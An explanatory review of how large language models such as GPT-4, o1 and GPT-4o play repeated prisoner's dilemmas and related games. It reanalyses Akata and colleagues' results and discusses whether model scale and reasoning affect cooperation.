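# Model scale and cooperation in repeated games: GPT-4, smaller models and their successors

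## Repeated prisoner's dilemmas and the meanings of scale

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, after training on enormous amounts of human writing. Economists and computer scientists now test these models with games they have long used to study human volunteers. The most famous is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate. Repeating the game with the same partner shows more than a single choice, such as whether a player goes back to cooperating after a betrayal.

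The question of whether larger models play the repeated game differently from smaller ones goes back to *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025). In that study, five models played one another for ten rounds at a time, and the best scorer, OpenAI's GPT-4, never cooperated again with a partner that had defected once. Later experiments have produced conflicting results, partly because they measure "larger" and "plays well" in several different ways. Companies are starting to let models negotiate and buy things for people, so Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, thinks the answer has economic consequences.

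### The game

Each player picks one of two moves, cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. Akata and colleagues used these payoffs, which also apply in all the worked examples below. The numbers are points for the player choosing the row.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 8 (R) | 0 (S) |
| Defect | 10 (T) | 5 (P) |

By convention, T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection, and S is the sucker's payoff. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Many economists also require 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot earn more by taking turns to exploit each other (e.g. Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024, *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*). Here 2R is 16 and T + S is 10, so the condition holds.

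Defecting earns 10 instead of 8 if the other player cooperates, and 5 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns more whatever the other player does. But if both players defect, they get 5 each, whereas they would get 8 each if both cooperated.

### When the players know the last round

Suppose both players know that there will be exactly ten rounds (a known horizon). It looks as if cooperation should now pay, since a player who defects early can expect retaliation. Backward induction, which means working out the last round first and reasoning back from there, removes that hope:

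1. In round ten there is no future left to protect. The round is a one-shot game, so both players defect.
2. In round nine both players already know what will happen in round ten. Nothing they do now can change it, so good behaviour earns no reward and bad behaviour costs nothing extra. Both defect.
3. The same reasoning applies to round eight, then to round seven, and so on back to round one.

*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) explains that always defecting is the only equilibrium in which both players act sensibly from every point of the game onwards.

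The conclusion depends heavily on each player expecting the other to reason the same way. A partner using grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects for ever. Against this partner, ten rounds of defection earn 10 + 9 × 5 = 55 points, ten rounds of cooperation earn 80, and cooperating for nine rounds before defecting in the tenth earns 82. Always defecting, the textbook answer, is by far the worst of these three plans. But if the partner also plans to defect in round ten, defecting from round nine is better (79 points against 77), and a partner who foresees that will want to defect in round eight. Repeating this reasoning removes cooperation one round at a time, starting from the end.

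Embrey and colleagues use a simple measure of how sure a player must be of the partner's good intentions before cooperation is worth trying. It assumes that the partner plays either grim trigger or always defect. Over ten rounds, a player who uses grim trigger gets 80 points against the first kind of partner and 45 against the second, while a player who always defects gets 55 and 50. The two strategies break even when the chance of meeting a grim-trigger partner is one in six. Above that, opening with cooperation does better on average, even though both players know when the game ends. So a player who cooperates in round one has not necessarily failed to think ahead, which matters when interpreting experiments that treat early cooperation as a sign of weak reasoning.

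### When the end is uncertain

With an indefinite horizon, the game continues after each round with a fixed probability δ, so players have no known last round to reason back from. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of arrangements that might get language models to cooperate, treats this uncertainty as essential for rational players to cooperate through repetition alone.

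The condition for cooperation takes a few lines to derive. Let both players use grim trigger. As long as neither defects, each expects

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A player who defects now gets T once and then P in every later round, because the partner never cooperates again:

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

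δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, this is (10 − 8) / (10 − 5) = 2/5, or 0.4. At that value, both plans are worth 13.3 points. The threat behind grim trigger is also credible, because once the partner is going to defect for ever, cooperating would earn 0 points a round instead of 5.

A game with a continuation probability of 0.4 lasts only 1.67 rounds on average, so surprisingly little expected future play is enough to sustain cooperation. At δ = 0.9 the average length is ten rounds, and the expected totals are 80 for cooperating and 55 for defecting at once, just as in the fixed ten-round game. But players can no longer earn 82 by defecting only in the last round, because they don't know which round that will be. A fixed-length experiment and a random-length one can therefore have the same average length and opposite theoretical predictions.

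Players need not cooperate even above the threshold, because if both expect defection, defecting forever is an equilibrium at any continuation probability. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment with human subjects, removes this uncertainty by telling them that their opponent is a robot playing grim trigger, so the threshold becomes an exact rule for when to cooperate. The critical value is 0.5 both in that game and in the prisoner's dilemma in *CoopEval*, which has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The 0.4 threshold is therefore specific to the payoffs used here and must be recalculated when they change.

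### Tit-for-tat and two rates

Tit-for-tat is a milder strategy than grim trigger. A player using it cooperates first, then copies whatever the other player did in the previous round. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980. Against a tit-for-tat player, permanent defection gives a higher total payoff than continued cooperation only when δ is below 0.4, the same threshold as for grim trigger. Defecting once and then returning to cooperation yields 10 now and 0 next round, instead of 8 and 8, so it beats continued cooperation only when δ is below 0.25.

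Researchers usually cannot see what strategy a model is using, if any, so they look at its moves. Affonso computes two rates from these moves. The reciprocation rate is how often a player cooperates just after the other has cooperated, and the forgiveness rate is how often it cooperates just after the other has defected.

These rates depend only on the previous round, and the word "forgiveness" can mislead. Tit-for-tat and grim-trigger players both have a forgiveness rate of zero, because both answer every defection with a defection. The two strategies can be told apart only when the partner defects and then returns to cooperation. The tit-for-tat player then cooperates again one round later, while the grim-trigger player keeps defecting, which lowers its reciprocation rate. Affonso takes high reciprocation with almost no forgiveness to be consistent with grim trigger, but these rates are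 also consistent with tit-for-tat.

### How a language model takes part

In Akata and colleagues' procedure, a model plays through text. A program turns the payoff table into four sentences, one for each combination of moves, giving the points each player would win. It puts these under a short introduction that describes the game as ten rounds with the same player. The history follows the rules and lists each side's choice and points for every earlier round. The text ends with a question about which option the model chooses. The program reads the answer, works out the points, adds a line to both players' histories and sends the whole text again for the next round.

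The prompt labels the moves with letters, such as Option J and Option F, and avoids the words "cooperate" and "defect" because a model was probably trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma and might respond to those words. Affonso keeps this three-part prompt, draws the letters at random from six pairs, and shuffles the order of the options.

Backward induction is the relevant theory, whether or not the model applies it, because the prompt states the number of rounds. Each request contains only the rules, the past moves and the points, so a model that formed a plan in round three has no record of it in round four and would have to work it out again from the history.

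### Three ways to play well

The table gives the arithmetic for four ways of playing against a partner that defects in round one and then cooperates for the remaining nine rounds.

| Strategy | Own score | Partner's score | Joint score | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 95 | 5 | 100 | 0% |
| Grim trigger | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Tit-for-tat | 74 | 74 | 148 | 90% |
| Always cooperate | 72 | 82 | 154 | 100% |

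The cooperation rate is the share of a player's own moves that are cooperative. Ranking these strategies by own score reverses their ranking by cooperation rate, while the joint score favors cooperation. The same ten moves by GPT-4 could therefore be fairly described as the best or the worst play, depending on the measure.

Akata and colleagues chose to measure each player's own score, dividing its points by the most it could have earned if both players had acted in its favour in every round. With these payoffs the maximum is 100, which a player can reach only by defecting in all ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates. Two players who cooperate throughout score 0.8 each, although no pair can earn more in total. A player's score also depends on its opponents. Always defecting earns 95 points against the partner in the table but only 55 against a grim-trigger player, so the top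 model in a pool of forgiving opponents could rank lower in a different pool.

### Four things called scale

In its literal sense, scale is a model's parameter count, the number of adjustable values set during training. Meta's Llama 2 70B has about 70 billion. This is the cleanest quantity to compare, but nobody has published it for most commercial models.

Researchers then use a model's tier as a proxy for its size. Developers tend to release families of models from one generation at different sizes and prices, with names that suggest their order. OpenAI has its Nano and Mini models, and Anthropic has the cheaper Haiku and the more expensive Opus. The more expensive model is presumably bigger, but how much bigger is unknown, and the models' training may also differ.

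A model's generation is a looser proxy for its size. GPT-5 Mini came after GPT-4.1 Mini, which came after GPT-4o Mini. A newer model is usually more capable than its predecessor, but the developer may have changed the data, the training methods and the size all at once, and a "mini" model can outperform a flagship from a couple of years earlier. If cooperation falls from one generation to the next, size is only one possible cause.

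Reasoning training teaches a model to write out a long chain of thought before it answers, which can raise its ability without adding parameters. A difference between a reasoning model and an ordinary one may therefore have nothing to do with size. Affonso's 25 models include Claude Haiku 4.5 both with and without its "thinking" mode, which comes close to isolating reasoning. Most comparisons are less controlled. Affonso compares GPT-5.4 with GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano to argue that cooperation rises with size within a generation, but the version numbers do not match and the sizes are undisclosed, so the comparison varies tier and perhaps also generation.

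OpenAI never published GPT-4's parameter count. Akata and colleagues call GPT-4 the largest model of its day and report that larger models generally did better, but they give a parameter count for only one of their five models, Llama 2 70B, and only because the number is in its name. GPT-4 was very probably bigger than the others, but that is an inference, and it isn't enough to plot cooperation against model size.

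### How people play

Human results give a sense of what counts as a high or low cooperation rate. Papers on language models commonly cite two such figures, and both need to be interpreted with some care.

Affonso gives an average human cooperation rate of about 37% in one-shot games, citing Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), a meta-study of 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. When Gächter and colleagues reproduced Mengel's regression, 0.370 was the constant, which is not an average but the rate the equation predicts for a game whose measures of risk, temptation and efficiency are all zero. Their own experiments do support a similar figure for students, who cooperated in an average of 2.96 of eight games, or 37%. Online workers playing the same games cooperated in 3.91 of eight, or 49%. Across all the payoffs and samples in their two main studies, the rate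 ranged from 28% to 64%.

Their games also allow a rough check on the payoffs used here. Two of the eight are close to 10, 8, 5 and 0 in temptation and risk, but one has a larger gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection and the other a smaller one. Students cooperated 45% and 33% of the time in these two games, and online workers between 48% and 64%. So 37% is a fair benchmark for students and probably too low for a broader group of adults. Recent language models cooperate much less than either group. The six that Tewolde and colleagues tested always defected in one-shot dilemmas, regardless of their size or whether they used reasoning. One-shot games therefore seem poorly suited to detecting any effect of scale on cooperation in current models.

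The other figure is for the last round of a game with a known horizon, where theory predicts no cooperation. Affonso puts the human rate at 10 to 20%, citing Embrey and colleagues among others. In Embrey and colleagues' data, the rate depends on practice. They reanalysed five earlier experiments in which people played the repeated game several times, with a new partner each time. In the first repeated game, last-round cooperation ranged from 10 to 37% across treatments, and from 14 to 22% in the three treatments with ten-round games. By the final repeated game, the rates in those three were 0, 7 and 27%, and the 27% comes from an experiment in which people played only two repeated games. In Embrey and colleagues' own experiment, with games of four or eight rounds, the rate was 8.0% over the first fifteen repeated games and 3.6% over the next fifteen.

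Early cooperation often rose with experience. In the ten-round experiments, between 36 and 61% of people cooperated in the opening round of their first game, and between 67 and 93% in the opening round of their last. Practised players tend to cooperate until some late round and then defect. That round gradually moves earlier as they gain experience, but even after thirty games they do not defect from the start.

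Embrey and colleagues also tested the common idea that people cooperate in longer games because they cannot reason back through so many rounds. They compared a four-round game with an eight-round game, using different payoffs so that players needed the same confidence in their partner for cooperation to be worthwhile. First-round cooperation rates were about the same in both games, mostly between 40 and 60%, whereas the idea predicts a higher rate in the eight-round game.

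A language model starts each game with no memory of earlier ones, so it resembles a person playing for the first time. For ten-round games, that suggests a human benchmark of 14 to 22% cooperation in the last round. But the model has very likely been trained on textbook accounts of backward induction, which most first-time players have not read. The 10 to 20% range is a reasonable benchmark for beginners, but high for anyone who knows the game.

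## How GPT-4 played against four other models in ten-round games

An experiment by Akata and colleagues raised the question of scale. They released a first version of the paper in 2023 and published the final one in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. They tested five models from 2022 and 2023, all since replaced by newer ones: OpenAI's text-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 and GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, and Meta's Llama 2 70B.

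Each model had to answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word), so it could not reason in writing before it chose. The researchers also set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most probable answer every time. Replaying a game would therefore produce much the same moves, so each pairing's result is closer to that of a single game than to an average over many.

The researchers also tried six smaller open models: two sizes each of MPT and Falcon, and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. They dropped all six because the models picked whichever option came first in the prompt more than 95% of the time. The small models' inability to play these games is a size effect of a sort, but the study has no comparison between known sizes among the models that could play. Llama 2 was the only family in the final line-up with several published sizes, and two of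 its three sizes had been dropped.

### Six families of games

In a two-by-two game, two players each choose between two options. The study covers 144 of these games, sorted into six families. In win-win games, one outcome is best for both players. In unfair games, one player can always win by playing properly. In cyclic games, no outcome is stable because at least one player always has a reason to switch. In biased games, the players gain by choosing the same option, but each prefers a different one. In second-best games, both players do better by settling for an outcome that neither likes most. The sixth family consists of the prisoner's dilemma and closely related games.

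The scores below use Akata and colleagues' one-sided measure, on which 1 is the best result a player could possibly get.

| Family | Games | Llama 2 | Claude 2 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-best | 108 | 0.486 | 0.735 | 0.473 | 0.692 | 0.763 |
| Biased | 396 | 0.632 | 0.794 | 0.629 | 0.761 | 0.798 |
| Cyclic | 162 | 0.634 | 0.749 | 0.638 | 0.793 | 0.806 |
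| Unfair | 171 | 0.641 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.833 | 0.836 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 63 | 0.731 | 0.838 | 0.807 | 0.841 | 0.871 |
| Win-win | 324 | 0.915 | 0.878 | 0.988 | 0.972 | 0.992 |
| Overall | 1,224 | 0.697 | 0.814 | 0.730 | 0.839 | 0.854 |

The total of 1,224 games is probably left over from an earlier version of the paper with fewer models. Five models make 25 pairings, counting who sits in which seat, and 1,224 is not a multiple of 25. It is 136 times nine, the number of pairings three models make, and one sentence in the published paper still refers to "the three LLMs". If the total is for three models, the prisoner's dilemma family contains seven different games, and the real total for five models was larger.

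GPT-4 comes first in every row, though often by a small margin. Its overall lead over text-davinci-003 is 0.015. Relative to the spread of the scores (Cohen's d), GPT-4 leads Claude 2 by 0.20, text-davinci-003 by 0.37, Llama 2 by 0.43 and text-davinci-002 by 0.70. By the usual conventions, the first three effects are small and the last is moderate to large.

Akata and colleagues were surprised that the models did so well in the prisoner's dilemma family, since people find those games hard. The scoring partly explains this. People struggle to keep up mutual cooperation, but doing so doesn't earn a very high score here. In a dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, two players who cooperate throughout score 0.75 each, while a player who exploits a cooperator throughout scores 1. GPT-4's average of 0.871 is more than steady cooperation could earn in such a game. However, the other games in the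 family have different payoffs, so the average alone can't show how GPT-4 earned it. Finding out requires the actual moves, which the study reports in detail for one dilemma, with the payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0 used in the examples above.

### The prisoner's dilemma, partner by partner

For this game the researchers added three scripted players. One always defects, one always cooperates, and one defects in the first round and cooperates in the other nine. Every player played against every other player and a copy of itself. GPT-4's results follow.

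| Partner | GPT-4's defections in ten rounds | GPT-4's points |
|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 9 | 45 |
| Always cooperates | 0 | 80 |
| Defects once | 9 | 90 |
| Llama 2 | 0 | 80 |
| Claude 2 | 7 | 43 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0 | 80 |
| text-davinci-003 | 8 | 83 |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 80 |

GPT-4 played a total of 40 rounds with four of its partners without either side defecting. Three of the four (the scripted cooperator, Llama 2 and text-davinci-002) cooperated with every player, whatever that player did. GPT-4 could have scored 100 points against each of these three by defecting throughout, which would have earned it 60 more points in total. A generally selfish player would have defected, at least once it noticed that these partners wouldn't punish it.

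Against partners that defected, GPT-4 seems to have played grim trigger. It cooperated with the constant defector in round one and defected in every later round. Against text-davinci-003 it scored 83 points, which only one combination of rounds can produce: one of mutual cooperation, one in which text-davinci-003 exploited GPT-4, one of mutual defection, and seven in which GPT-4 defected while text-davinci-003 cooperated.

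Across the eight games, GPT-4 defected in 33 of 80 rounds (41%), compared with 46% for text-davinci-003 and 88% for Claude 2. So it is odd that Akata and colleagues attribute GPT-4's strength to the way it "does not cooperate with agents but mostly just chooses to defect". Their later description is more accurate: GPT-4 starts with full cooperation and shifts to defection after a bad experience.

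The well-known finding that GPT-4 never cooperates again after the other player defects holds for its games with the scripted players and text-davinci-003, but not for its games with Claude 2. In one of these, GPT-4 scored 43 while defecting seven times. The only combination that gives this total is one round of mutual cooperation, seven of mutual defection, and two in which GPT-4 cooperated while Claude 2 defected. A strict grim-trigger player can be exploited this way only once, so GPT-4 must have cooperated again after Claude 2 had defected. With the seats swapped, Claude 2 earned 68 points, which implies that it exploited GPT-4 three times.

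Averaging each player's score over its eight partners produces another surprise.

| Player | Average own score | Average partner's score | Moves that were defections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defects | 80.0 | 20.0 | 100% |
| Claude 2 | 78.9 | 27.0 | 88% |
| GPT-4 | 72.6 | 59.5 | 41% |
| text-davinci-003 | 63.3 | 53.3 | 46% |
| Defects once | 53.8 | 80.0 | 10% |
| Llama 2, text-davinci-002, always cooperates | 51.0 | 87.3 | 0% |

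On these averages, GPT-4 comes third, behind Claude 2 and a script that ignores its partner's moves, although Akata and colleagues write that GPT-4 "plays generally better than all other agents" in this game. Their statistical test appears to compare GPT-4 with the combined average of the other seven players, which is 61.3. GPT-4 beats that average, but this is a much weaker claim than beating each player.

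The ranking also depends almost entirely on which partners are included. Three of the eight cooperate unconditionally, and Claude 2 scored 98 points against each of them while GPT-4 scored 80. Without those three, the averages are nearly tied, at 68.2 for GPT-4, 68.0 for always defecting and 67.4 for Claude 2. The gap between GPT-4 and Claude 2 in this game therefore reflects how readily each exploited partners that didn't retaliate.

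### One defection and nine rounds of retaliation

The researchers included the script that defects once to test whether a model would resume cooperating with it. GPT-4 did not. It played exactly like the grim-trigger player in the earlier worked example and earned 90 points, where steady cooperation would have earned 72. By retaliating, GPT-4 gained two points a round and its partner lost eight, so the joint total fell from 154 to 100.

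GPT-4 played well against this particular partner. The script cooperates from round two onwards whatever GPT-4 does, so GPT-4 had nothing to gain by forgiving it. The best strategy is to defect in all ten rounds, which earns 95 points. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected in every round.

Permanent defection can score worse than cooperation when the partner reacts, as most partners of interest do. Suppose a partner defects by accident in round one and plays tit-for-tat from then on. If GPT-4 responds with permanent defection, it gets 0 in round one, 10 in round two while the partner is still copying its earlier cooperation, and 5 in each of the remaining eight rounds, for a total of 50. If it keeps cooperating, it gets 72. Defection therefore scores 22 points less than cooperation here, although it scored 18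 more against the scripted partner. An experiment with a partner that cannot respond will tend to make an unforgiving strategy look better than it is.

GPT-4's retaliation was fairly robust to small changes in the prompt. Akata and colleagues shuffled the order of the options, changed the letters that stood for them, and replaced points with dollars or coins. GPT-4 and the defect-once partner both cooperated in at most 10% of rounds in every combination except two that used coins. Akata and colleagues also tried longer games, explicit goals, two cover stories and outcomes described in words, and reported that GPT-4 still tended not to forgive.

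When the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 started cooperating again after the defection. The researchers took this idea from experiments with people, who also forgive more readily when a defection may have been an accident, although those experiments used games with no fixed end. Forgiving is sensible if mistakes happen, because a single defection is then weak evidence that the partner is hostile, and defecting permanently in response makes the loss from an accident permanent. The model had the same number of parameters with and without the extra sentence, so its unforgiving play is not a fixed property of a model of that size.

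*Nicer Than Humans* (2024), in a review of earlier experiments, contrasts Akata and colleagues' unforgiving models with a study by Mei and others in which the same models cooperated more than people do. The two results are compatible, because an unforgiving player that never defects first will cooperate 100% of the time with friendly partners and almost never with hostile ones. GPT-4 shows both patterns in the same figure.

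### A game that needs coordination

In the Battle of the Sexes, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 could not do well without much regard for its partner's preferences. A couple want to spend the evening together, but one prefers football and the other ballet. If both choose football, the one who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7. If both choose ballet, the scores are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets any points. People who play this game repeatedly often end up taking turns.

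Akata and colleagues paired GPT-4 with a script that alternated between the two options, starting with the one GPT-4 prefers. GPT-4 chose its preferred option in all ten rounds. It matched its partner in five of them and earned 50 points, when following the pattern would have earned it 85. Hard-nosed self-interest doesn't explain this, because GPT-4 lowered its own score. GPT-4 behaved the same way when the researchers changed the wording and labels. When they gradually altered the payoffs, it switched to whichever option it now preferred and kept choosing that one.

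GPT-4 did notice the pattern. Asked to predict its partner's next move, it got the alternation right from round five onwards, and from round three when predicting as an outside observer of the same game. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) connect this with a wider "knowing-doing gap" in language models, which can often state what another player will do without using that knowledge to choose their own move.

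The researchers then had GPT-4 predict the other player's move and use that prediction to choose its own, a method they call social chain-of-thought prompting. With this prompt, GPT-4 took turns from round five onwards. It matched its partner in eight of the ten rounds, which works out at 71 points instead of 50.

They then tested the prompt on 195 people recruited online, who played ten rounds of each game and earned a penny for every point. They told participants only that their opponent might be a person or a machine. All of the participants played against GPT-4, which was given the ordinary prompt for some and the social prompt for the rest.

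In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated with GPT-4 more often and scored higher when it had the social prompt. The data favoured a difference in scores over no difference by about 80 to 1. In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt made joint cooperation slightly more common but did not change participants' scores, and the data favoured no difference in scores by about five to one. People were also more likely to think the prompted version was human.

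The experiment is a reason for caution about attributing differences between models to scale, because GPT-4, with the same parameters, coordinated badly or fairly well depending on whether it had to write down a prediction first. In the main comparison, no model was asked for a prediction. A larger model may have more knowledge that a one-token answer doesn't bring out, in which case the rankings would understate the effect of size. But the smaller models might have improved just as much with the same prompt. The results don't show which is true, because only GPT-4 was tested with the social prompt.

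### Two models from the same tier

Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 seems like a natural way to test whether size is what matters. The two models are probably about the same size, because both carry the davinci name that OpenAI used for the largest tier of its GPT-3 line, though OpenAI published no parameter count for either. The later model differs mainly in its training.

In the prisoner's dilemma, text-davinci-002 cooperated in all 80 rounds. It earned nothing in the ten rounds against a partner that always defected. Against partners that always cooperated, text-davinci-003 cooperated in round one and then defected nine times, scoring 98 points. Against a script that defected once, it retaliated once and went back to cooperating, scoring 74 points, the same as a tit-for-tat player. But it cooperated with the constant defector in six of ten rounds, and this combination is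 hard to match to any textbook strategy.

The two davinci models are also far apart in the wider set of games, where the older scored 0.730 and the newer 0.839. That gap is about seven times the gap between text-davinci-003 and GPT-4. If the two davinci models are the same size, the largest gain in score between successive OpenAI models in this study came without an increase in parameters.

Part of this may come from a tendency to pick the first option in the prompt, as the Battle of the Sexes results suggest. Text-davinci-002 and Llama 2 chose football, which was listed first, in every round of that game, whichever player they were. They did so even when they preferred ballet and their partner always chose it, so switching would have earned them 10 points a round instead of nothing. Neither fairness nor self-interest explains that choice.

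The payoff table for the prisoner's dilemma lists cooperation first. If the prompt kept that order, Llama 2 and text-davinci-002 may have cooperated perfectly only because they habitually picked the first option, the same fault that led to the exclusion of the six smaller models. The evidence isn't conclusive, because text-davinci-002 also scored 0.988 in win-win games. A model that ignored the payoffs would be unlikely to score that high unless the better option also tended to come first in those games.

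If this explanation is right, text-davinci-003 cooperated less than its predecessor because it had started responding to the game, not because it was less inclined to cooperate. The comparison would still count against size as the cause, since the two models are probably about the same size, but it would show a difference in basic competence. A weak model that cooperates 100% of the time would also need checking before anyone calls it nice. Swapping the order of the options is an easy check, which Akata and colleagues describe for GPT-4, the model least in need of it.

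### Whether the top score shows planning

Akata and colleagues don't claim that GPT-4 plans better over long games than smaller models do, though its scores have encouraged that idea. The closest statement from their side is in *AI Meets Game Theory*, Helmholtz Munich's press release for the study, which says GPT-4 "excelled in games demanding logical reasoning", particularly when it put its own interests first.

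Later summaries of the research don't support the popular claim either. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) describes the models in Akata and colleagues' experiment as good at games that reward self-interest and worse at coordination. It also treats ordinary language models, without added memory or tools, as systems that "do not plan future steps of interaction ahead". The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues interprets the GPT-4 result as unforgiving play, and concludes from several benchmarks that scale doesn't reliably improve strategic behaviour in social settings. *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (2025) says in its review of earlier work that larger models reason better about other players in repeated games but do worse at long-horizon planning. This is the opposite of the popular claim, but it is weak evidence because it is a single sentence that relies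 on citations.

The longer games in Akata and colleagues' robustness checks don't support the claim either. GPT-4 still did not return to cooperating after the other player defected, and repeating the same response over more rounds requires no more foresight than repeating it nine times.

The last round is a better test, because a player that looks ahead should notice that the other player can no longer retaliate. In further experiments on this, GPT-4 did not change its behaviour at the end. In the main results, it also cooperated in round ten of its four fully cooperative games, although it knew the number of rounds and would have earned 10 points instead of 8 by defecting. It didn't respond to the chance of the game continuing either, whereas people often cooperate more when future rounds are likely. Akata and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 "may lack mechanisms for backward induction and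 long-term strategic planning", and suggest that training to predict the next token keeps it focused on the immediate context.

GPT-4 didn't defect in the last round, but that doesn't prove it was unable to plan ahead. A player that values its partner's points could see the end coming and cooperate anyway, and GPT-4 had only one token in which to answer. Its indifference to the continuation probability is stronger evidence that it didn't plan ahead, because even a kind player that does so has a reason to care how long the relationship will last.

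GPT-4's score is not evidence of planning, because a script that always defects, with no memory or foresight, averaged more points. GPT-4's own style of play requires only a little more than that script. A grim-trigger player has to remember whether its partner has ever defected, but it never has to consider how many rounds are left.

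## The view that more capable models cooperate less

In Akata and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4 could not reason in writing before choosing its moves. Reasoning models, which developers began releasing in late 2024, routinely reason in writing before they answer. Researchers who tested these models in social dilemmas found that they often cooperated much less than non-reasoning models. Some concluded that cooperation doesn't automatically come with greater ability and may decline as ability grows.

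Proponents of this view argue that it takes a few steps of reasoning to find that defection is the dominant move in a one-shot dilemma. A model that answers at once may skip these steps and fall back on habit, which is usually to share, because developers train their models on human feedback that favours considerate answers. A model that reasons first is more likely to find the dominant move and relies less on habit. If every member of a group reasons this way, they all end up poorer than the members of a group that cooperates without reasoning.

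In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) took the idea from research on people. In a 2012 experiment by Rand, Greene and Nowak, people who decided faster were more likely to contribute to a group project, which suggested that generosity is intuitive and selfishness calculated. Psychologists still dispute that interpretation. Li and Shirado also point out that models could have shown the opposite pattern, because the gain from free-riding might be obvious at once, while it might take reflection to work out that everyone loses if they all free-ride.

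### Adding reasoning to GPT-4o

Li and Shirado's first experiment used a one-shot public goods game, the group version of the dilemma. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a common project, which doubles them and divides them equally among all four. A contribution of 100 points returns only 50 to the contributor. Each player ends up with 200 points if everyone contributes and 100 if nobody does.

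Without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When Li and Shirado made it write five or six steps of reasoning first, cooperation fell by about 60%, and adding more steps did not restore it. With fifteen steps, the cooperation rate was 33%. In a separate test, they showed GPT-4o its first answer and asked it to reflect, consider the outcomes and respond again, which reduced cooperation by 57.7%.

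This is the best causal evidence for the pessimistic view, because the model and its parameters stayed the same. Random noise would lower a rate of 96%, but only towards 50%, so it can't explain a fall to 33%.

The reflection test is weaker evidence. Asking for a second answer hints that something was wrong with the first. Nearly all the first answers were cooperative, so a model that tends to change its answer when questioned would have produced the same fall in cooperation.

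It is also unclear whether reasoning improved GPT-4o's arithmetic or changed its goal. The prompt never told GPT-4o to earn as many points as possible, but in one five-step example that Li and Shirado describe, its last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". GPT-4o seems to have added the selfish goal itself once it had to treat the choice as a problem to solve.

### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

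Li and Shirado then compared three pairs of commercial models, each pair from one developer. The table gives the share of 100 one-shot trials in which each model cooperated.

| Developer | Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 95% | 96% |
| OpenAI | o1 (reasoning) | 16% | 20% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96% | 100% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 3% | 2% |
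| DeepSeek | V3 | 3% | 23% |
| DeepSeek | R1 (reasoning) | 0% | 0% |

The OpenAI and Google pairs fit the argument almost perfectly. DeepSeek's pair fits less well because V3, though not a reasoning model, already defected in 97% of prisoner's dilemmas. Li and Shirado suggest that DeepSeek may have used different training data or put less effort into prosocial values. GPT-4o and V3 are both non-reasoning models, yet the gap between them is wider in the prisoner's dilemma than the gap between GPT-4o and o1, and almost as wide in the public goods game.

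Greed doesn't fully explain the reasoning models' behaviour. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of 100 points to give to a partner who has none and can't respond. A player who cared only about its own points would give nothing. Yet o1 gave away 42% on average, against 50% for GPT-4o, and R1 gave 28% although it never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. Perhaps these models defect partly because they expect the other player to defect, or because they recognise a standard problem with a standard answer.

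The researchers also tested whether models would give up points to punish somebody who had taken points from a third player. GPT-4o did so in 98% of trials and o1 in 59%. The rate fell less for Google's models, from 100% to 81%, while DeepSeek's reasoning model punished more often than its ordinary one. Li and Shirado treat this kind of punishment as a form of cooperation because the punisher gives up points to uphold a norm.

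They tentatively suggest that training on human preferences produces the generosity, and that the selfishness may come from the history of reasoning techniques. Some of those techniques go back to programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. The explanation for the selfishness is hard to test. A simpler possibility is that reasoning models, which developers train largely on problems with a correct answer, keep the points because doing so earns more in these games.

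### Mixed groups over ten rounds

Li and Shirado tested whether low cooperation spreads, which would make it matter more. They formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 in all five possible mixes, and had each mix play a ten-round public goods game 100 times.

All-GPT-4o groups kept cooperating at close to 100%, while all-o1 groups stayed at around 20%. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o began at 95% and o1 at 20%. GPT-4o then cooperated less and o1 more, until the group settled below 50%. o1 earned more than GPT-4o within mixed groups because it profited from GPT-4o's contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less. A user who compared the two models inside one group would therefore prefer o1, although a group in which every user chose o1 would earn the least.

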